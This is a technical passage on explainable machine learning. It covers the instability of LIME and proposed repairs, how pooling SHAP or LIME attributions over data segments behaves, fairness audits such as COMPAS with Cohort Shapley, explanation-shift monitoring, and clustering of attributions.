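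In tabular LIME, the bins make some jumps in the coefficients unavoidable. In the earlier example of a linear model with slope $a$ and four bins between −10 and 10, an input at 4.99 gets the coefficient $3.33a$, the same as an input at 1. An input at 5.01 falls in the next bin and gets $10a$. The coefficient triples over a distance of 0.02, so the Lipschitz estimate is at least $333|a|$, although the model's slope is constant.

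Sampling noise also inflates the estimate. With $f = x^3$, $s = 1$ and 1,000 perturbations, the true LIME slope changes by 0.03 between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.1$, a ratio of 0.3. But chance alone typically makes two estimated slopes differ by about 0.3, a ratio of 3. A search for the maximum also tends to pick the pairs with the most noise. This is why Kelodjou and colleagues call stability between runs a necessary condition for similar explanations of similar inputs.

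Some of the sensitivity comes from the model itself. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove that smoother models allow steadier explanations from SHAP and several other methods. Whether an explanation should be steadier than its model depends on its use. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the parts that hold steady.

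### Perturbations unlike any real input

Amoukou and Brunel list among LIME's weaknesses that its sampling ignores correlations between features. For example, if two standardised, normally distributed features, such as two measurements of the same tumour, have a correlation of 0.95, they differ by more than one standard deviation in about 0.2% of real cases. Independent sampling produces differences that large in 48% of perturbations. The surrogate then largely describes how the model responds to inputs unlike any in its training data.

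*GLIME* reports a typical distance of about 0.7 between a LIME perturbation and the original ImageNet photograph, on a scale where an all-black image is at distance 1.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show how unfamiliar inputs can mislead. They set the weights of a neural network by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours, so the correct attributions are known. They then tested a common fidelity score, which adds pixels to an image in order of attribution and measures how the output changes. The score's ranking of attribution methods correlated at 0.42 with the correct ranking. When they made the network respond erratically to colours outside its design, as trained networks may do, the correlation fell to 0.02. The experiment did not test LIME, but LIME also interprets a model's output on altered inputs. Explanations built on artificial inputs can also be deliberately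 manipulated.

### Repairs that reduce the noise

S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, keeps adding perturbations until the choice of features is reliable. LIME's lasso step admits features one at a time, and at each step it takes the one most correlated with the error that remains. When two features are nearly tied, chance decides between them. S-LIME therefore tests the gap $\Delta$ between the top two. If $v$ is the variance of the individual terms whose average is $\Delta$, the same feature should win in a repeat run, with a risk of error of at most $\alpha$, when

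$$\Delta > z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the matching cut-off of the normal distribution. If the gap is too small, the program computes $z = \Delta/\sqrt{2v/n}$, increases the number of perturbations to $n(z_\alpha/z)^2$ and starts again. For example, if 1,000 perturbations give $z = 0.8$ and the accepted risk is 5%, it asks for about 4,200.

On the breast cancer data, this raised the Jaccard index to 1 for the top one, two, three and four features, and to 0.85 for the top five. For the two sepsis patients, the top-five index rose from 0.26 and 0.18 to 1 and 0.78. This took up to 10,000 perturbations in the cancer test and 100,000 in the sepsis test, against 1,000 for LIME. Zhou and colleagues did not test plain LIME with as many perturbations, so the results show the value of more perturbations rather than of the stopping rule. The cap on perturbations is necessary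 because no number of them can separate two equally important features.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, accept that LIME's explanations are noisy and report how uncertain each one is. Their method, BayesLIME, treats the gap between model and surrogate as normally distributed error, with larger variance for more distant perturbations. It estimates the same coefficients as LIME from the same perturbations, but gives each a credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of perturbations, so the method can predict how many more it needs to reach a chosen width. For images of the digit 4, the prediction ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter levels of certainty, which suggests that a fixed default number will be too high for some inputs and too low for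 others.

Slack and colleagues treated LIME's or KernelSHAP's own coefficient after 10,000 perturbations as the true one, and checked how often 95% intervals from 100 perturbations contained it. The intervals did so 91% to 97% of the time for their version of LIME and 88% to 98% for their version of KernelSHAP. The intervals therefore measure sampling noise within the chosen neighbourhood. In the table for $x^3$, the intervals at radius 1 and radius 2 are far from overlapping, although both describe the same model at the same point. Slack and colleagues prove that with unlimited perturbations the uncertainty about the coefficients vanishes, but the error from fitting a straight line to a curved model remains.

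They also report explanations that were 53% more stable on average, as measured by the Lipschitz estimate. The intervals cannot explain this gain because they leave the coefficients unchanged, but the test also used "focused sampling", which queries the model mainly on perturbations where the surrogate is most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, focused sampling settled within a few hundred queries, while random sampling took more than 1,000.

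### Repairs that change the neighbourhood

Zafar and Khan's DLIME avoids random perturbations. It groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every point on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It then finds the training point nearest to the input and fits a linear model to that point's cluster. No step is random, so the Jaccard distance between runs was zero in all six tests.

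That result follows from the design and does not show that the explanations were right. Zafar and Khan did not measure fidelity, and they used only two clusters per dataset. The hepatitis data had 80 usable patients and 20 features, so each regression was fitted to few points. Visani and colleagues warn that DLIME may approximate the model badly where training points are sparse. DLIME uses the same points to explain every input in a cluster, so each explanation is close to a segment-level one, but the segment may contain half the data. Two almost identical inputs near the border between clusters can still get different explanations.

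With OptiLIME, from Visani and colleagues, the analyst sets the fit required of the surrogate, for example an $R^2$ of 0.9, and the program searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. Since stability rises with width, this should also give the most stable explanation at that level of fit. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 2)$, where $R^2$ is $5/(5+s^2)$, the search would return an effective radius of about 0.75. For $f = x^3$ at zero, no width reaches 0.9, because $R^2$ is always 0.6.

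The search takes time. In the one-feature example, it tried 60 widths for one input. It also gives each input its own neighbourhood. Visani and colleagues applied OptiLIME to a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 features. An extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. But the program had used a wider kernel for the older person, so some of the gap between the two coefficients could come from the difference in width. Zhou and colleagues add that OptiLIME doesn't reduce the noise at any given width.

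*GLIME* changes how LIME draws its perturbations, because most of them may have almost no weight in the fit. With 20 superpixels and a kernel that uses Euclidean distance and a width of $\sigma = 0.25$, an image with one superpixel switched off has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and an image with half of them off has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. The penalty on the size of the coefficients then outweighs the data and pulls every coefficient towards zero. On 100 ImageNet photographs, two LIME runs at this width had a top-20 Jaccard index of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 perturbations, and the surrogate's $R^2$ was close to zero. This diagnosis depends on the distance measure, because with the angle-based distance that LIME's software uses for images by default, an image with half its superpixels off keeps a weight of 0.50.

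One version, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each patch on with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and weights all perturbations equally. It converges to the same coefficients as LIME with exponentially fewer perturbations, and in the tests its explanations stabilized after 200 to 400. This stability is weaker evidence at the narrowest width, $\sigma = 0.25$, because GLIME-Binomial then switches a patch off only about once in nine million draws. A few hundred perturbations would almost all be unaltered copies of the photograph, so the runs would agree without showing which patches matter. The comparison is more meaningful at widths of 1 and above, where GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer perturbations than LIME.

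Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds normally distributed noise to the pixels and needs no replacement colour. Its coefficients estimate the model's slopes averaged over nearby images, instead of the effect of removing patches. Its surrogates fitted their neighbourhoods better than LIME's, but the analyst still has to choose the amount of noise. In a small study with ten participants in each part, people rated GLIME's explanations of correct predictions at 3.37 out of 5, against 2.96 for LIME. For wrong predictions, the ratings were 3.42 and 2.33.

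### Newer repairs and the problem of comparing them

Recent proposals alter other parts of the procedure. *Green LIME* uses the statistical theory of experimental design to plan the perturbations, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) changes the surrogate. That paper also describes GMM-LIME, which makes its perturbations follow the structure of the data and adjusts the width until the surrogate is stable and fits well.

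For images, Knab and colleagues replace LIME's segmentation algorithm with a large pretrained segmentation model such as Segment Anything. Their program scores whole objects and can then split the important ones into parts. Zhang and colleagues' tests on a hand-built network provide some independent evidence that better segmentation helps. They scored explanations from 0 to 1 on how well the explanations picked out the relevant pixels. LIME scored above 0.6 with Segment Anything, between 0.5 and 0.6 with its default algorithm, and below 0.5 with another standard algorithm.

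A more robust method, meaning one that gives similar explanations for similar inputs, is not necessarily more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two models simple enough that the correct attributions can be derived from them. LIME was the least robust of the three methods, but its attributions were the closest to the correct ones.

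*Beyond Feature Importance* (2026), which compares ways of describing clusters of data, notes that sampling noise makes LIME's explanations hard to combine into a description of a cluster. Averaging over many inputs reduces that noise but does not remove the effect of the kernel width, because every explanation in the average depends on a kernel width, which is either the same for all inputs or, with OptiLIME, different for each one.

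## Averaging attributions over a given segment

Suppose an analyst has a segment, such as all working days or all patients aged 40 to 49, and an explanation of every prediction in it. Let $\phi_{ij}$ be the attribution of feature $j$ for input $i$, and let $n$ be the number of inputs in the segment. Pooling replaces the $n$ attributions of each feature with a single number. Different methods of pooling can rank the features differently.

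### Pooling rules and what they hide

In a hypothetical segment of ten inputs, feature A adds 2 to every prediction. Feature B adds 3 to five predictions and subtracts 3 from the other five. Feature C adds 20 to one prediction and nothing to the other nine.

| Pooling rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi_{ij}$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean absolute value | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert\phi_{ij}\rvert$ | 2 | 3 | 2 |
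| Mean square | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi_{ij}^2$ | 4 | 9 | 40 |
| Median | middle value of $\phi_{ij}$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The signed mean keeps the direction of an effect, but opposite effects cancel, so B looks irrelevant. The mean absolute value avoids this cancellation, but it loses the direction of every effect and gives A, which affects all ten inputs, the same score as C, which affects only one. The mean square gives C by far the highest score because of that one input. The median is zero for both B and C, even though none of B's attributions is close to zero.

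By default, the SHAP software package ranks features by the mean absolute value of their attributions. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) shows what this ranking misses in a model that predicts from 1994 US census records whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. Capital gains ranked third, with a mean absolute value of 0.73, but were among the three most influential features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours were in the top three for 34%, even though their mean absolute value was only 0.43. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, the gap between the largest and smallest attribution, because a few people had unusually large losses.

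Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten developers, all of whom used the default ranking in their work. Seven of them then examined a model with that ranking alone, and again with three more rankings added. These were based on the range of a feature's attributions, that range without the most extreme 5% at each end, and how often the feature made the top three. The extra rankings made the developers less certain that they understood the model. After studying the top-three ranking, one examined diastolic blood pressure more closely and found patients with recorded values below 20, which were probably missing or mistyped. Participants also worried about the time it would take to compare four rankings. This part of the study had seven participants, who all saw the rankings in the same order, so it can show what extra rankings may prompt but not how often they prevent mistakes.

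Squared attributions divide up the variance of the predictions only if the squaring happens before the Shapley formula is applied. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, first measure how far knowing a set of features moves the expected prediction from the overall average. They square that distance and apply the Shapley formula to the squares. Averaged over the dataset, the results sum to the variance of the predictions. For the bicycle-rental model with the product term, the four background days have predictions of 60, 80, 130 and 190, with a variance of 2,525. The method assigns 450 of this to temperature and 2,075 to the type of day. Squaring ordinary SHAP values and then averaging gives 425 and 2,050, which is 50 short. This is because the interaction has a variance of 100, but SHAP gives each feature half of the interaction, which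 contributes only 25 once squared.

### Averaged SHAP values add up

By efficiency, each input's SHAP values sum to its prediction minus the average background prediction. Write $\bar f_B$ for that average and $\bar f_G$ for the mean prediction in the segment. Averaging both sides over the segment gives

$$\sum_j \bar\phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x^{(i)}) - \bar f_B\bigr) = \bar f_G - \bar f_B$$

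where $\bar\phi_j$ is the signed mean for feature $j$. Take the two working days among the four background days, with all four as background:

| Input | Prediction | Temperature | Type of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-degree working day | 60 | −15 | −40 |
| 20-degree working day | 80 | 15 | −50 |
| Mean | 70 | 0 | −45 |

The signed means sum to −45, which is the segment's mean prediction of 70 minus the overall mean of 115. The type of day accounts for all of this difference. The mean absolute values, 15 and 45, sum to 60, which doesn't correspond to any difference between predictions.

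LIME coefficients lack this property. The surrogate only approximates the model's output, even at the input it explains, and LIME fits a new intercept for every input, so the coefficients have no common reference value. In the earlier example of a shape covering four superpixels, LIME's coefficients accounted for only half of the rise in the output. Their averages over a segment of images that all contain the shape also account for only half, whereas averaged SHAP values account for the whole rise.

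An analyst can use averaged LIME coefficients to rank features or to estimate a typical slope, but not to divide the difference between two segments' mean predictions among the features.

### Pooling LIME explanations of text

Text raises a further problem because most words are absent from most documents. Ribeiro and colleagues needed a score for each word's overall importance when they chose which LIME explanations to show a user. They added up the absolute coefficients and took the square root:

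$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |\phi_{ij}|}$$

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, a study usually known by its acronym GALE, object that this rewards frequency. A word like "the" can come out on top through thousands of tiny coefficients. Their first alternative divides the sum of absolute coefficients by the number of documents in which the word has a nonzero coefficient. That treats the word as having a similar effect wherever it occurs, so a word that matters a lot in one class of documents loses importance if it also turns up in others.

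Their second alternative, homogeneity weighting, favours words whose influence is concentrated in one class. For each class $c$ it computes the word's share of importance,

$$p_{cj} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in c} |\phi_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in c'} |\phi_{ij}|}}$$

and then the entropy $H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$, which is zero when all the importance falls in one class and largest when the classes share it equally. The final score is

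$$I^H_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

Suppose there are two classes of newsgroup posts, on hockey and on medicine. The word "the" occurs in 1,000 posts, and its absolute coefficients sum to 50 in each class. "Puck" occurs in 20 posts, all about hockey, and its coefficients sum to 9. If these two words have the highest and lowest entropies, the scores are:

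| Word | Ribeiro and colleagues' score | Average per occurrence | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| puck | 3 | 0.45 | 3 |

Van der Linden and colleagues tested the three rules on two neural networks. One classified the sentiment of sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews, and the other sorted newsgroup posts into 20 classes. For each rule, they deleted words from every test document in order of pooled importance and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The original score did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and no better for the first few deletions. Both alternatives did clearly better, with the average per occurrence slightly ahead on sentiment and homogeneity weighting ahead on the newsgroups. The researchers suggest the ranking differed because an explanation in a two-class task covers both classes,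 while in a 20-class task it covers only the predicted one.

The test favours LIME somewhat, since LIME also works by deleting words, but all three rules share that advantage, so the comparison between them is sound for deletion tests. Homogeneity weighting, however, always gives the word with the highest entropy a score of zero, even if that word strongly affects predictions in every class. The rule is therefore suited to finding what distinguishes segments, but not what they have in common.

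All these rules require explaining every document first. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2024) identifies the amount of computation this takes as the main obstacle to standard pooling methods for text.

### The background decides the question

Pooled SHAP values also depend on whether the background is the whole dataset or only the segment. Take the model

$$f = 3X_1X_2$$

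where $X_1$ follows a standard normal distribution and $X_2$ is independently 1 or −1 with equal chance. The segment consists of all inputs with $X_2 = 1$.

With the whole dataset as background, the average prediction is 0. Knowing only one of $X_1$ and $X_2$ leaves the expected output at 0, because the other averages to 0. Knowing both gives $3x_1x_2$. The Shapley formula splits this equally, so each feature gets $1.5x_1x_2$. The average of $|X_1|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, so within the segment both features have a mean absolute attribution of about 1.20.

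With the segment as background, $X_2$ is 1 in every background input. Knowing $X_1$ now moves the expected output to $3x_1$ whether or not $X_2$ is known, and knowing $X_2$ never changes it.

| Background | SHAP value of $X_1$ | SHAP value of $X_2$ | Mean absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | $1.5x_1$ | $1.5x_1$ | 1.20 and 1.20 |
| Segment only | $3x_1$ | 0 | 2.39 and 0 |

The first row compares the segment's inputs with the population, where $X_2$ could just as well have been −1 and reversed the sign of the prediction, so $X_2$ helps explain why inputs in the segment differ from the rest. The second row compares the segment's inputs with each other, and $X_2$ can't explain anything there because it never varies. A bank would need the first kind of background to find out why young applicants score lower than other people, and the second to find out what separates one young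 applicant from another.

The example comes from *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026), which uses the product as part of a larger model. The paper compares methods that credit a feature with none of its interactions and methods that credit it with all of them. Over the whole dataset, the first kind gives $X_1$ an effect of 0 and the second gives it $3x_1x_2$. Within the segment, with the segment as background, both give $3x_1$. The paper proves that if two methods fill in unknown features in the same way, any disagreement of this kind comes entirely from interactions. Changing the background can therefore remove disagreements between methods as well as change the question. Recomputing the SHAP values is manageable for one given segment, but takes a lot of computation when an algorithm is trying out many candidates.

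With the segment as its own background, $\bar f_B$ equals $\bar f_G$, so the signed means must sum to zero:

$$\sum_j \bar\phi_j = \bar f_G - \bar f_G = 0$$

In fact, if every input in the segment serves as background, each feature's signed mean is zero. Averaging SHAP values over the segment is the same as applying the Shapley formula to the average expected output,

$$a(S) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(x^{(i)}_S,\, x^{(k)}_{-S}\bigr)$$

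Both indices run over the same inputs, so swapping them changes nothing, and $a(S)$ equals $a(N \setminus S)$. Now consider feature $j$ joining a set $S$, which contributes $a(S \cup \{j\}) - a(S)$. Let $T$ contain all the features that are neither in $S$ nor $j$ itself. When $j$ joins $T$, the contribution is

$$a(T \cup \{j\}) - a(T) = a(S) - a(S \cup \{j\})$$

This is the same amount with the opposite sign. Every set has such a counterpart, and the Shapley formula gives both sets the same weight, so the two amounts cancel.

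Mase and colleagues note the same cancellation for a whole dataset, which is why they use squares. To find what drives differences inside a segment, an analyst should pool absolute values or squares. The signed means are still useful as a check. If they are far from zero, either the background was a small sample of the segment or the SHAP approximation was poor.

### Averaging removes noise but not shared error

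LIME and KernelSHAP estimate attributions from random samples, so each estimate contains noise. Suppose the estimate for input $i$ is

$$\hat\phi_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $b$ is an error common to all the explanations and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent errors with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The signed mean of the estimates is then the true signed mean, plus $b$, plus the average of the $\varepsilon_i$. Because independent variances add,

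$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i\right) = \frac{1}{n^2}\,n\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

and the expected squared error of the pooled value is $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Going from one explanation to 100 cuts the noise to a tenth and leaves $b$ as it was.

LIME's kernel width produces this kind of error if the analyst wants the slope at the input itself. In the earlier example of $f = x^3$, LIME's slope exceeds the derivative by $3s^2$ at every input, where $s$ is the effective radius of the neighbourhood. With $s = 1$ and 1,000 perturbations, averaging 100 explanations near $x = 0$ narrows the estimate from 3.0 ± 0.2 to 3.00 ± 0.02 but leaves it about 3 above the derivative, which is practically zero there.

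A less obvious source of shared error in SHAP is the background data. To save time, analysts often use one sample of the data as the background for every input. In the additive rental model, temperature's SHAP value is 2 times the difference between the day's temperature and the background average. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the average of 100 background days is typically off by half a degree, which shifts every temperature attribution by 1 rental in the same direction. Averaging over 10,000 inputs doesn't reduce this error, but using a larger background sample does.

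The formula applies only to signed means. Absolute values and squares make noise look like importance because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. If the model ignores a feature and the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the feature's mean absolute value approaches about $0.8\sigma$ as the segment grows, and its mean square approaches $\sigma^2$. A simple correction for squares is to explain each input twice with independent random draws and average the product of the two estimates. The independent errors then average out, but any error the two estimates share remains.

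### Small segments

The error formula treats the segment as a fixed list of inputs. Often the segment is a sample from a larger group, such as this year's patients standing in for future ones, and then the choice of inputs adds variation too. If the true attributions have variance $\tau^2$ within the group, the signed mean has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{n}}$$

Even when the attributions are exact, the $\tau^2$ part of the variance remains. If one feature's attributions have a standard deviation of $\tau = 15$ in each of two segments, a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm will detect a difference between the signed means four times out of five when the true difference is about $2.8\,\tau\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs in each segment. That is about 13 with 20 inputs per segment and 1.3 with 2,000.

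Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how groups shrink quickly when a fairness auditor combines race, gender and age. Standard measures with fixed thresholds then produce alarms that are mostly noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara replaces the thresholds with hypothesis tests adapted to group size, and identifies when a group is too small for any test to be informative. These audits compare outcomes, but group size affects pooled attributions in the same way.

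Using a small segment as its own background also distorts the attributions, because each input is part of the average it is compared with. For a linear model and a segment of $n$ inputs, this reduces the mean square of the attributions by a factor of $(n-1)/n$ on average. The reduction is negligible with 1,000 inputs, but with two it is one half. A segment with a single input always gets attributions of zero.

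### Comparing whole distributions

Two segments can have the same average attributions and still differ in how the attributions vary. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) compares entire distributions by testing whether a classifier can tell the segments apart. The analyst trains the model on a third of the data and computes SHAP values for the rest. The analyst then trains a second classifier, the inspector, on half of those SHAP values to predict which segment each person belongs to, and measures its AUC on the other half. The AUC is the probability that the inspector gives a random member of one segment a higher score than a random member of the other. If the attributions have the same distribution in both segments, the AUC of any inspector is one half.

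They define equal treatment as independence between attributions and group membership, and prove that it is stricter than demographic parity, which requires only that predictions have the same distribution in each group. Each prediction is the sum of its attributions plus a constant, so identical attribution distributions imply identical prediction distributions, but the reverse is not true. For example, if a model adds two test scores, one group might score low on the first test and high on the second, while the other group has the same scores with the tests swapped. The totals then have the same distribution in both groups, but the attributions do not.

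The comparison needs the same background for both groups. If each group serves as its own background, every mean signed attribution is zero, and the groups differ only in the shape of their distributions, which a linear inspector can easily miss.

On US census data, Mougan and colleagues found several pairs of groups with nearly identical predictions and different attributions. The table uses the census's labels for the groups:

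| Prediction task | Groups | AUC from SHAP values | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Income | White and Black | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Employment | Other and Black | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same address as a year earlier | Asian and Mixed | 0.75 | 0.51 |

For randomly assigned groups on the income task, the AUC from SHAP values was 0.50. The AUC also depends on the inspector. For one model, it ranged from 0.63 with a decision tree to 0.82 with logistic regression, so an AUC near 0.50 may only mean that the inspector was weak. A high AUC doesn't show that the difference is unjust, either. Education was a major source of the differences in the income task, and statistics can't determine whether a model may use it.

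The same paper tries LIME coefficients as the inspector's input, using artificial data. In one scenario the model used a feature correlated with group membership, and in the other it ignored that feature. LIME and SHAP gave similar AUCs in both, but the results with SHAP were more stable. LIME also took considerably longer, though the speed test used a tree-based model, which favours SHAP. A more basic disadvantage of LIME is that the proof that equal attributions imply equal predictions doesn't carry over to its coefficients, because the proof relies on the attributions adding up to the prediction.

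Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, apply the same test to time periods, comparing data from when the model was built with data that has arrived since. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, explains that this is useful because the true outcome is usually still unknown when a deployed model makes a prediction, so nobody can measure its accuracy directly.

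In one experiment, the outcome was the product of two standard normal features plus noise. The correlation between the features was 0 in the old data and 0.2 in the new. With 50,000 samples from each period, tests on each feature alone found no change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on their SHAP values found changes in both (p-values below $10^{-147}$). Each SHAP value is roughly half the product, and the average product rises from 0 to 0.2. The average prediction rises with it, so monitoring the predictions would also have caught this shift. Monitoring SHAP values is more useful than monitoring predictions when changes in two features offset each other, as with the two test scores. It also avoids false alarms about features the model doesn't use, because their SHAP values stay at zero. A shift in SHAP values doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate.

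### Cohort Shapley values in a fairness audit

The usual SHAP calculation fills in unknown features from background data, which can create impossible combinations. It also requires access to the model. Cohort Shapley, the method that Mase and colleagues introduced, needs neither artificial inputs nor the model itself. For a target person $t$ and a set of features $S$, it finds everyone in the data who matches $t$ on those features and averages their predictions:

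$$v_t(S) = \frac{1}{|C_{t,S}|}\sum_{i \in C_{t,S}} \hat y_i$$

Here $C_{t,S}$ is the cohort of matching people and $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for person $i$. The Shapley formula then turns these averages into attributions. For continuous features, the analyst has to decide how close two values must be to match.

Avoiding artificial inputs can change the result considerably. For one neighbourhood in a dataset of Boston house prices, a Shapley calculation with a single reference input ranked the crime rate as the most important feature, while Cohort Shapley ranked it among the least important. Mase and colleagues attribute the difference to an artificial input unlike any real neighbourhood, for which the model predicted a very low price. However, some cohorts in their method contain very few people, which makes the averages unreliable.

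In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021), the same three researchers applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The data covered 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. The tool's code is secret, and race is not among its inputs. Mase, Owen and Seiler counted a defendant as predicted to reoffend if the risk rating was in the upper six of ten levels, and averaged the attributions by race:

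| Feature | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.067 | −0.101 |
| Prior convictions | +0.016 | −0.024 |
| Age | +0.012 | −0.018 |
| Felony charge or not | +0.003 | −0.004 |
| Gender | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Sum | +0.098 | −0.148 |

Each sum is the difference between a group's rate of "will reoffend" predictions and the overall rate, so the tool made this prediction 9.8 percentage points more often than average for Black defendants and 14.8 points less often for White defendants. Race accounts for about two thirds of each gap. Its attribution was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White defendant, so no positive and negative values cancelled out in its group averages.

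A SHAP calculation that changes the model's inputs would give race an attribution of exactly zero, since the tool doesn't use race. Cohort Shapley instead measures how much an observer learns about the prediction from a person's race. It can therefore detect discrimination through features that stand in for race, but it can't prove discrimination, because a legitimate feature missing from the data could produce the same pattern.

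The method also works on actual outcomes. For recorded reoffending, race had an average attribution of +0.032 for Black defendants and −0.048 for White defendants, about half as large as for the predictions. For the outcome minus the prediction, the average was −0.035 for Black defendants and +0.054 for White defendants, so the tool's predictions differed by race more than the recorded outcomes did. Mase and colleagues checked the uncertainty of these averages with 1,000 random reweightings of the data. They draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair, which they say depends on missing variables and on expert judgement about the right comparison.

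### Explaining a change in the mean prediction

Averaged SHAP values can explain why a model's mean prediction changes between two periods. The analyst uses the first period as background data and averages each feature's SHAP values over the second. These signed means sum to the change. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) divides the same change among subgroups of the data instead of features. It describes each period by conditional probabilities, such as the share of applicants who have a job and the share of employed applicants who earn under $50,000. A decision tree supplies the subgroups, with one conditional probability for each split.

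In the rental model with the product term, suppose all days are either 10 or 20 degrees. Between two periods, the share of weekend days rises from 25% to 50%, and the share of weekend days that are warm rises from 50% to 75%. Half of the working days are warm in both periods. The mean prediction rises from 92.5 to 122.5. Changing the weekend share first adds 22.5 and then the warmer weekends add 7.5. In the other order, the warmer weekends add 3.75 and the weekend share adds 26.25. The averages over the two orders are:

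| Change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More weekend days | 24.4 |
| Warmer weekends | 5.6 |
| Warmer working days | 0 |

Averaging SHAP values over the second period gives the same 24.4 for the type of day and 5.6 for temperature. The subgroup version also shows that the effect of temperature came entirely from weekends.

This calculation is exact when the model is a decision tree. For other models, the mean prediction inside a leaf, one of the tree's final subgroups, can change between periods. Bewley and colleagues combine these changes into one extra factor, which they report as the unexplained part. For a forest of trees, they try each tree and keep the one that leaves the least unexplained. For a neural network, they grow a surrogate tree to minimize the unexplained part. On a diabetes dataset, their ten-leaf surrogate left 8.1% unexplained, compared with 73% for an ordinary surrogate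 of the same size.

The tests of the method covered 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, using trees with eight leaves. The unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model. The tests also checked the attributions by reweighting the data to change one conditional probability at a time and comparing the effect on the mean prediction with that probability's attribution. The median correlation was above 0.998.

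An explanation that leaves only a small part unexplained isn't necessarily the only one. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%, depending on the tree. Two trees could both leave almost nothing unexplained but divide the patients into different subgroups, giving different explanations of the same change.

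## Finding segments by clustering attributions

An analyst often doesn't know beforehand which conditions change a model's behaviour. Clustering can suggest them by grouping inputs whose attributions look alike. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every input, which gives a table with one row per input and one column per feature.
2. Run a clustering algorithm on the rows.
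3. Average the rows within each cluster.
4. Describe each cluster in terms of the inputs, for example "weekends above 20 degrees".

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, called this "supervised clustering". They also gave a fast, exact algorithm for computing the SHAP values of tree models, which makes the first step practical. It took 0.08 seconds to explain a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features.

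The bicycle-rental model with the product term shows why the attributions are worth clustering. Its four background days have these SHAP values:

| Day | Temperature | Type of day |
|---|---|---|
| 10-degree working day | −15 | −40 |
| 20-degree working day | 15 | −50 |
| 10-degree weekend day | −25 | 40 |
| 20-degree weekend day | 25 | 50 |

In the raw data, the two working days are 10 units apart, while the two 10-degree days are 1 unit apart. Clustering the raw data into two groups would therefore pair days of equal temperature because of the units. SHAP values are all measured in rentals. The two working days are 32 rentals apart and the two 10-degree days are 81 apart, so clustering the SHAP values separates working days from weekends.

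The cluster averages are 0 and −45 for working days, and 0 and 45 for weekends. They show that the type of day matters. The temperature attributions for cold and warm days cancel out, so the averages don't show that each extra degree adds 2 rentals on working days and 6 at weekends.

Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Clusters in Explanation Space*, tested whether such clusters match real groups. They took four datasets with known classes and merged the classes into two. They then trained a random forest to tell the two merged classes apart, and clustered its SHAP values to see if the original classes reappeared. The scores below are adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match:

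| Data | Hidden classes | Clusters of raw data | Clusters of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16 artificial classes | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Pictures of clothing | 10 types of garment | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Brain scans | 4 age groups | 0.04 | 0.15 |
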